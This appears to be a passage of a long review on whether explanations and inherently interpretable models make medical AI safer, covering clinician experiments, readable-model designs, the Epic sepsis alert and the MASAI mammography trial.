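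Accuracy may have fallen more on the diagnoses that the bias affected. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers scored accuracy as the share of all assessments that were correct, and each case had three assessments. If a model misled clinicians only about pneumonia, the average would understate the fall in accuracy for that diagnosis.

In this study the explanation showed the fault, but clinicians did not act on it. One likely reason is that nearly 67% of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Someone who has never heard of a model relying on the wrong cue may not treat a highlighted collarbone as a warning. The researchers also suggested that clinicians needed more practice with heatmaps, and that text might describe a model's behaviour better than an image. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance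 to notice a pattern.

A vignette study of 92 radiologists had a similar result. Over 2,760 decisions, neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this study but left it out of the 51 studies they included because people had designed its explanations by hand.

### Studies that reported harm

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) is often cited as evidence that explanations can backfire. In the study, 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient, from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best. The researchers themselves wrote the recommendations shown to clinicians and made one in three wrong.

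Some recommendations came with four features of the patient's history said to have influenced the model. Others came with prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. A third kind came with a placebo explanation, which stated only that the system used the patient's diagnostic codes. Clinicians scored 0.357 without any recommendation.

| Explanation | Score with correct recommendation | Score with wrong recommendation |
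|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians made significantly worse choices when they received wrong advice explained with patient features than when they received no advice. Their score fell by 0.095, but wrong advice without any explanation lowered it by 0.059. The explanation may have caused the remaining 0.036, though Jacobs and colleagues report no significant difference between wrong advice with and without it. When the explanation gave prescribing rules instead, the score was slightly higher than with wrong advice alone. The experiment is good evidence that explanations did not protect clinicians from bad advice, but only weak evidence that the patient-feature explanation made their choices worse.

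In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten hospital doctors in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten past COVID-19 patients in a vignette study. For each patient, they saw a prediction of whether the patient needed a hospital bed, with three kinds of explanation. The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

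Ud Din and colleagues present the 86% as compliance on the misclassified cases, but it covers all the cases. Even if doctors agreed with every correct prediction, they must still have accepted 72% of the wrong ones to reach 86% overall.

These doctors saw explanations for every case, so nobody knows how often they would have accepted the predictions without them. The order of the cases may also have encouraged agreement, since each doctor saw five correct predictions before the five wrong ones. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Some of those patients were borderline, so agreeing with the AI about them may have been reasonable.

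*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians and medical students, most of them physicians. Across eight kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses, half trusted the AI's false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most wrong answers, but each kind of explanation was tested with only one false diagnosis, so a difficult X-ray could account for the difference.

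Some results favor explanations. The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes a study in which clinicians with explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. But in three of the 11 studies the review groups as having well-calibrated trust, some clinicians still relied on the AI too much, particularly when explanations felt very reassuring or time was short. Together, the studies with clinicians provide strong evidence that explanations often fail to protect against wrong advice, but much weaker evidence that explanations usually add to the harm.

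### The argument from ersatz understanding

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, gave a general reason to expect false reassurance. They argue that explanations of opaque models produce "ersatz understanding", a feeling of understanding without the real thing. Their argument has five steps:

1. A post hoc explanation comes from a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the outputs of the model that makes the prediction.
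2. The imitation cannot be perfect, so the reasons it gives are not necessarily the reasons for the prediction.
3. Such reasons are unlikely to help users understand how the model works.
4. Users nevertheless come away with the impression that they understand it better.
5. This makes them overconfident. They also tend to combine the reasons with what they already believe into a misleading story, so they may end up further from the truth than if they had seen no explanation.

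Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should not make explanations a strict requirement for medical AI. They would put more weight on clinical trials of how a device performs when its intended users operate it, at least for riskier devices.

The first step does not apply to every method. Grad-CAM, for example, uses the network's own gradients rather than training a second model, although its maps can still be misleading. The third step also does not necessarily follow from the second, because an imperfect account can be informative. Saliency maps gave researchers investigating the COVID-19 models useful leads, which they then tested. Babic and colleagues accept this use of explanations in research but object to requiring them for approval.

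The last two steps are claims about how people behave, and the article is a policy argument with no experiment of its own. The fourth step has some support, since ophthalmologists in one study overestimated how well they had understood explanations. The evidence for the fifth, from Jacobs and colleagues and others, is mixed.

The JAMA study also shows that unfaithful explanations are only part of the problem. Its heatmaps correctly indicated that a biased model was using the bones, but clinicians still followed the model. If explanations do not reliably help clinicians catch errors, a regulator has good reason to test the device in use, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

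Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to drugs, which doctors prescribe because they trust the approval process, often without knowing the details of the trials. The comparison is limited because a drug contains the same chemical everywhere, while a model may rely on a cue found only in the hospitals that supplied its training data. A trial of a model in one place therefore gives less assurance about how it will perform elsewhere than a drug trial does.

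### Why a wrong answer can seem well supported

Readers tend to judge an explanation by whether it looks medically sensible, and a heatmap over the lung looks sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong. Lack and colleagues cite research in which an apparent explanation raised trust even though its content was random. Clinicians may be less easily persuaded. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, adding the placebo explanation to a recommendation did not make it more influential or lead clinicians to rate it as significantly more helpful. In the intensive care experiment reported in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, explanations did not significantly increase adherence to the AI's suggestions. Several participants commented that the factors listed did not seem physiologically plausible.

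People also look for evidence that confirms what they have just read. If a rationale gives "haziness at the base of the left lung" as the reason for a diagnosis, the doctor looks there, may find something that fits, and pays less attention to the rest of the film. Experiments by Vinas and colleagues show how a wrong label can keep doctors from seeing the evidence against it. Physicians gave the drug to fewer of the "less sensitive" patients, so they saw fewer recoveries in that group and the label looked correct. Physicians who treated more of these patients rated the drug as more effective for them.

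Checking an explanation takes effort. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, summarise earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easier to check the answer than to accept it blindly. A heatmap rarely does this, because the doctor still has to read the film. Two of the Pavia doctors, who thought aloud while they worked, spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP explanation and more than 30 on each decision tree. Overall, the ten doctors also liked SHAP best, and Bergomi and colleagues warn that its simplicity may encourage over-reliance.

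Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, measured what physicians looked at when an AI's advice was dangerous. In a simulated intensive care room with a mannequin as the patient, 19 physicians chose drug doses, saw the AI's recommendation alongside four explanations, and could then change their minds. They looked at the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation drew 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. The physicians' ratings of how useful an explanation was did not correlate with how often they had looked at it.

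Whether or not an AI explains its output, doctors may also follow it because disagreeing could count against them in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice trials about a missed brain bleed and a missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the condition and the radiologist had not, mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time in the first case and 78.7% in the second, more often than when the AI had missed it too. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist if they knew the AI's error rate. Both cases involved a missed disease, so they give doctors a reason to act on an AI's alarms, but not to trust it when it reports that a patient is healthy.

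### Written rationales from language models

A language model can give a fluent medical argument for a wrong diagnosis. Lack and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning, with phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", resembles a person deliberating. Readers may then treat the model as an expert colleague and defer to it on questions very different from those it has answered well. Lack and colleagues do not claim that written reasoning always increases deference.

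*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised vignette study of the effect of written reasoning. In the study, 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4, by then an old model, in one of three formats.

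| Format of the advice | GPT-4's diagnosis correct | Gain in radiologists' accuracy over no AI | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of those with little or no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning therefore did not cause false reassurance in this study. It did not help radiologists catch errors either, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it did.

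Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this statistically. But when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer made a significant difference.

The strongest evidence of false reassurance in the experiment comes from the answers presented as lists of diagnoses. Radiologists write such lists themselves, so a wrong answer in that format may look like ordinary professional work. But the lists were wrong on seven cases and the step-by-step answers on four, so the groups were partly responding to errors about different patients. If the extra cases were harder, radiologists might have made the same mistakes without the AI.

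The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of experience, which may be why step-by-step reasoning did not mislead them the way written explanations misled laypeople in Xu and colleagues' study. A patient who asks a chatbot about a mole lacks the medical training to question a confident explanation.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

One approach is to design explanations that slow the reader down. Both of the small studies with positive safety results in Ud Din and colleagues' review did this. Showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, and specialists benefited most. Showing evidence for and against a diagnosis also improved accuracy, and it made clinicians' trust better match the AI's performance. A doctor who sees only the supporting evidence has to think of the objections alone, so showing the evidence against a diagnosis counters confirmation bias. Both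 findings need to be tested in larger trials. Bjelogrlic and colleagues also note that designs that force people to think are less convenient to use, and staff on a busy ward may not tolerate them.

Another option is to have people decide before they see the advice. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested this on a judgement task outside medicine. Of the participants who saw the AI's assessment first, 24.2% went along with at least one of its three errors, compared with 21.1% of those who judged first, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deciding first also made little difference to final accuracy in Xu and colleagues' study. It may preserve an independent opinion, but it does not make people stick to that opinion when the AI disagrees.

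Few clinicians in the JAMA study knew about biased models, which suggests that training might help. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all participants had received AI training, and some were randomly assigned to see erroneous advice from a language model. Bjelogrlic and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that training did not eliminate automation bias. The trial cannot show whether training reduced the bias, because it had no untrained participants for comparison.

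Knowing about AI can also lead clinicians to reject good advice. In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Two thirds of the recommendations were correct, and clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning tended to make worse choices. Training therefore has to teach clinicians which outputs to doubt, because general distrust of AI would lead them to reject its correct advice as well as its errors.

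## Models built to be readable

A hospital can use a model that people can read instead of trying to explain an opaque one. In an inherently interpretable model, the explanation is the computation itself, so it matches what the model does. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) contrasts this with the usual practice of attaching a separate explanation to a black box. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. Readable models have restrictions on their form, such as a small number of variables or a requirement that predicted risk never falls with age.

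Point scores are a familiar kind of readable model in medicine. A doctor might add one point for old age and two for low blood pressure, then look up the risk for the total. Physicians have built hundreds of these scores by hand. RiskSLIM, a program that Rudin helped develop, searches for the whole-number points that best fit the data and penalizes each variable it includes. If a score adds points where it should subtract them, or the reverse, anyone who reads it can see the mistake.

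### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which multiplies each variable by a fixed weight and adds up the results. But a rule-learning program trained on the project's data produced the strange rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

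The rule matched the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Software that treated asthma as a sign of low risk could have led hospitals to send such patients home without the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected that pattern, but they had no way to know what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more intensive care and so looked safe to send home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients.

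Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to this problem in a retrospective study of 14,199 patients, of whom 10.9% had died. They used a generalized additive model, which has one curve for each of the 46 variables:

g(p) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

Here p is the predicted risk of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each curve f converts the value of one variable into points. The link function g is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so any total corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. Logistic regression has the same form but allows only straight lines, while these curves can bend or jump. The most accurate version also had ten terms for pairs of variables, such as age and cancer, each shown as a coloured grid.

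For example, a baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 points, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else contributes zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%. If the patient also has asthma and the asthma curve subtracts 0.3 points, the predicted risk drops to 24%.

A doctor can see from the graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and can edit the curve. Setting it to zero returns this patient's predicted risk to 30%, and redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.3 points raises the risk to 37%. Neither edit changes the other curves. Retraining the model without the asthma variable is less predictable, because the curves for related variables, such as wheezing, could change to take over its effect. Doctors have to judge how large the correction should be, because it would be unethical to withhold care from asthmatic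 patients to measure their untreated risk.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the error. The test patients came from the same dataset as the training patients, so the asthmatics had usually gone to intensive care too. The low risk of death the model predicted for them matched their outcomes, and correcting the curve would probably have lowered the test score. Data from other hospitals might not have helped if those hospitals also treated asthmatics intensively. The model predicted deaths under usual care, but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know the risk of death without that care.

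Caruana (2017) concluded in a talk that even an AUC of 0.95 on test data does not make a model safe to use on patients, and that an expert must be able to understand and edit the model first.

In this case a readable model first revealed a fault, whereas explanations were not what first revealed the best-known shortcuts in medical images. Each curve belonged to a named variable, and doctors already knew which way the asthma curve should go. The 2015 model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These patterns had gone unnoticed in the earlier project, and Caruana and colleagues suspect they have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

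Other curves were harder to judge. Risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because retirement changed people's insurance or activity. It jumped again at 86, which could reflect how doctors treat the very old or be an accident of the data. Readers can easily see such jumps but cannot tell from the graph whether to remove them.

Larger models are also harder to read. The same study included a model with 3,956 variables that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody could carefully read all of its more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers displayed the six that added most to each patient's risk. A mistake in a term that rarely reaches the top six could go unnoticed for a long time.

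### Readable designs for images

An additive model needs variables that each mean something on their own. The brightness of a single pixel has no such meaning, so researchers have designed other kinds of readable models for images.

In a concept bottleneck model, the diagnosis depends only on scores for clinical concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis on stored knee X-rays. One network scores ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, and a small second network turns the scores into a grade. If the first network scores a flaw in the image as a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that score and the grade will update. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers simulated such corrections.

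The known fault of this design is leakage, in which concept scores carry information about things other than their concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that included no 4s or 5s. The correct answer was always no, so the concepts were useless for telling odd digits from even ones. Yet a second network that received only the two scores told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This was possible because the scores were not exactly zero and varied with the shape of the digit.

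In another of their tests, the right answer depended on three independent concepts, but the bottleneck had scores for only two. A network reached an AUC of 0.875 when given the true yes-or-no values of those two concepts, and 0.999 when given the bottleneck's scores, because the scores also contained information about the missing concept.

A "bone spur" score could similarly contain traces of which hospital took the X-ray. The radiologist would not see them, and changing the score could affect the grade in ways she did not intend. *Certified, Not Explained* (2026) notes that leakage inflates accuracy and makes corrections less reliable. One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this returned accuracy to about 50% on artificial data with uninformative concepts, as expected. But Mahinpei and colleagues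 found that even yes-or-no answers can leak a surprising amount of information if there are enough of them.

*Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) points out that radiologists' concept labels are expensive, and that the links a model learns between concepts and diseases may be spurious. A concept detector can also rely on a shortcut.

Some systems first map the anatomy in a scan, then diagnose from the map. Koh and colleagues group a 2018 system for retinal disease, by De Fauw and colleagues, with concept bottlenecks. In a system of this kind, one network marks the layers of the retina and any fluid, and a second network computes the diagnosis from that map. A doctor can compare the map with the scan, but cannot see how the second network gets from the map to the diagnosis. Mistakes in the map carry over into the diagnosis, and the second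 network cannot use any sign of disease that the map has no category for.

Rudin uses bird identification to illustrate prototype models. The network stores typical patches from its training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and finds the closest match to each in a new photograph. It then multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to score each species. The model actually computes its scores from these similarities and weights. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so a reader can see which patches matched without knowing why. For example, two mammogram patches might both show a mass with spiky edges, but the network may have matched them because they were equally bright.

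*Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) applied a prototype model to breast masses on stored mammograms and used a radiologist's advice to keep the explanations from relying on irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist can reject a prototype taken from the wrong part of an image but cannot rule out that the model is matching it on the wrong property. When sonographers used a prototype model to estimate fetal age, its explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy.

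A simpler approach restricts how a network combines different parts of the image. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) divides a chest X-ray into 64 squares. The network scores each square independently, and the average of the 64 scores determines the result. A map of the scores therefore shows exactly how much each square contributed. In one X-ray that the model wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, the map highlighted the chest drain. Grad-CAM and two related methods, applied to an ordinary network, also highlighted the drain, though less clearly.

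This model cannot combine signs that are far apart on the film, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs. The map does not reveal a cue that covers the whole film, such as the contrast of a particular scanner, because the cue affects all the squares alike. The map also does not show what the network responded to within a square.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models wherever possible. For data with meaningful variables, such as age or blood pressure, she finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well, contrary to the common belief that a model must be opaque to be accurate. Readability can also increase accuracy, because it helps people find mistakes in the data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset,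 and correcting the data after reading the models helped much more.

Like Afroogh and colleagues, she argues that a separate explanation cannot be fully faithful to a black box. If one explanation in ten is wrong, users cannot know which to trust. A black box also makes it hard to take account of facts outside the data. If a doctor using a point score learns that a patient lives alone, the doctor can see that the score leaves this out and adjust the decision. With a black box, the doctor may not know whether the model already accounts for it. Finally, complicated models need more data entry. If a form has 130 items and staff make a mistake on 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

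Rudin expects good readable models to exist because many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The larger this group is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for a given task. Rudin acknowledges that finding one can take a lot of computation and expert time, and that companies earn more from secret models.

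She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators should ban black boxes when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. This would be useful even if she is wrong about accuracy, because buyers could see what they gain from a black box.

She overstates how well interpretability reveals faults in image models. She writes that if Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network had been interpretable, or even explained, its dependence on the type of X-ray equipment would have been visible. But most regions of those films were each enough to identify the hospital, and Wienholt and colleagues acknowledge that their map cannot isolate such a widespread cue.

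### Evidence on accuracy

Many people still believe in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin calls a myth. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, presents the trade-off as a general trend. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports only a limited loss of accuracy from readable models, and notes that nobody has formally studied the loss in statistical performance.

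Retrospective comparisons on medical data mostly show small differences. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) reports one such comparison, using networks that compute a map of evidence for each disease and average it to get the diagnosis. The figures below are AUCs.

| Task | Readable model | Readable | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (patient records) | Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.849 |
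| Return to hospital within 30 days (patient records) | Additive model with pairs | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| 14 labels on chest X-rays | MedicalPatchNet | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| Diabetic eye disease (photographs) | Soft-CAM version of VGG-16 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

The results for patient records support Rudin. In both rows the black box is LogitBoost, which combines many small models and was the better of the two opaque methods that Caruana and colleagues tested. The table does not include the neural networks of the 1990s, which beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data. That would put them roughly level with the additive model.

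Newer studies do find that readable models perform worse than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model 0.900. The additive model used splines, a type of smooth curve that Caruana and colleagues had found less accurate than the more flexible curves they preferred. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of curve.

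*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) used past cases to test readable rules for allocating donor kidneys. The system decided 93.5% of cases with such rules, and its average decision cost was 9.1% higher than that of XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees. About two thirds of the difference came from a difficult 14.2% of kidneys. A hospital could therefore use readable rules for most cases with little increase in decision cost and review the hard ones more closely, although XGBoost also performed poorly on that difficult group.

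The small differences on images are only partly reassuring, because MedicalPatchNet missed more findings than the ordinary network. Its average sensitivity across the 14 labels was 76.3%, compared with 79.8% for the ordinary network, although its specificity was 0.7 points higher. It was also noticeably worse at detecting pneumonia, for which larger squares worked better.

Soft-CAM changes some networks very little. A standard ResNet-50 averages its feature maps and then weights them, while the Soft-CAM version weights them first and then averages. Both orders give the same result, so any difference in accuracy comes from training. The Soft-CAM version had an AUC of 0.983 for pneumonia on chest X-rays, against 0.988 for the original. Making such a network readable mostly means displaying a map it could already have provided. VGG-16 has several layers after its feature maps, so its result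 in the table is better evidence that a real change in design can preserve accuracy.

Designs that reveal more than location have a mixed record. Koh and colleagues' knee model had a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. But knees were a favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On photographs of birds, concept bottlenecks misidentified the species 19.9% to 24.3% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Leakage may also account for some of the knee model's accuracy.

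Wienholt and colleagues tried two prototype models on their chest X-rays. One performed close to chance, and the other made meaningful predictions for only a few labels. The researchers used the default settings, so better tuning might have helped. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) calls it an unsolved problem to build truly interpretable models that are as accurate as black boxes, particularly for images. Rudin's claim is therefore well supported for tables of meaningful variables. For images, the readable models that most reliably match black boxes show where the evidence is without identifying it.

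### When a less accurate model might help patients more

The ethicist Alex John London argues against choosing a readable model over a more accurate one without evidence of a compensating benefit, writing that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Members of the public seem to agree with him to some extent. In a study using citizens' juries, participants were less likely to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other settings.

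*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) replies that patients benefit from a model only through what clinicians do with it. Clinicians may reject accurate advice from a system they find opaque, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Some also want a tool to direct their attention to part of an image, and for that they may care more about understanding its output than about its accuracy. The paper concludes that always preferring the more accurate model could also harm patients.

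Suppose a black box is correct for 92 of 100 patients and a readable model for 90. Also suppose that staff correct one of the black box's eight errors and four of the readable model's ten, and never overrule a correct answer. The final decisions are then right for 93 patients with the black box and 94 with the readable model, which leads to better decisions only because staff caught more of its errors.

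The argument therefore depends on how clinicians behave, and Hatherley and colleagues offer no new data on that. Experiments with explanations give little reason to think that clinicians will catch more errors just because they can see a model's reasons. Clinicians also don't always reject opaque advice. Physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments followed meaningless labels that came with no explanation. A readable model may do more good before release, when developers and doctors have time to inspect and edit it, as with the asthma curve.

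None of these studies shows that a readable model reduced errors in live use. The accuracy comparisons all used stored data. Researchers on the 1990s project preferred logistic regression for their patients, but Caruana and colleagues do not report whether that choice prevented any harm. *TTE-CAM* (2026) cites a study reporting that an inherently interpretable model made screening for early diabetic eye disease faster and more accurate. To show that readability itself reduces errors, a trial would have to give some clinicians a readable model and others the best available black box, then compare their patients' outcomes.

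## What has kept deployed medical AI reliable

A hospital can compare a model's outputs with what happened to patients, even if no one can interpret the model. An outside team made this comparison for the Epic sepsis alert three years after its release and found serious faults. Researchers in Sweden compared AI-supported mammography with ordinary screening in a randomised trial and found a benefit. Neither study separately tested the effect of explanations.

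### The Epic sepsis alert

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes it as a form of logistic regression. It used variables such as laboratory values and medication orders to give clinicians a score from 0 to 100, and it alerted them when the score exceeded a set threshold. A person could in principle read a model of this type, but Epic kept the details proprietary, so Epic's model is a black box in Rudin's second sense.

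In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a retrospective test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. At the usual threshold, only 12% of alerts were correct. In 1,000 hospital stays, the model would raise alerts for about 180 patients and catch roughly 23 of the 70 or so who had sepsis.

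Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Part of the gap between Epic's results and the study's came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had used billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise and not clinically meaningful in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The researcher added that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms.

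The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after they had acted, when a warning was of little use. Similarly, a chest drain reveals a collapsed lung that doctors have already found. Anyone who saw the list of variables could have suspected the problem without any patient data, but showing how badly the alert performed required counting the patients it missed.

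Results elsewhere were similar on average but varied widely. The meta-analysis pooled three studies and got an AUC of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first version, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed the new version in live use across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The old version ran silently for comparison. At each site, the researchers picked the threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

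| Health system | Threshold score | AUC | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

The old version's AUC on these patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version was better at every site, but its AUCs somewhat overstate its performance. It gives no reliable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before then, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

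Wong and colleagues evaluated the scores and not any reasons displayed with them, so their study cannot show whether explanations helped or hurt. The improvement coincided with a less readable model, changes to its design and local tuning. All four systems had tuned the model, so the data cannot show how much the tuning contributed. The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died.

In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study. Like the hospital that never installed the corrected wrist-fracture model, they had not benefited from the update.

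### The MASAI trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether AI could reduce radiologists' reading workload without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading.

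Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

1. The software, Transpara, gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads examinations that score below 10, and two read those that score 10.
3. The radiologist knows the score from the start but first reads the images without any marks.
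4. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious spots, each with its own score from 1 to 98.
5. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the instruction is to recall unless the alarm is obviously false.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The figures below come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*; Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, which reports the final results; and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

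| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found, which was 338 ÷ (338 + 82) in the AI group. The increase was statistically significant, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

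The result for interval cancers is less clear. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the whole interval was below 1.2. It met that standard, but the trial did not show that it prevents interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. AI probably found some of the other 65 earlier than the next screening would have, while others might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade, non-invasive cancers than the control group. The trial has not reported data on deaths.

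### Whether the marks deserve the credit

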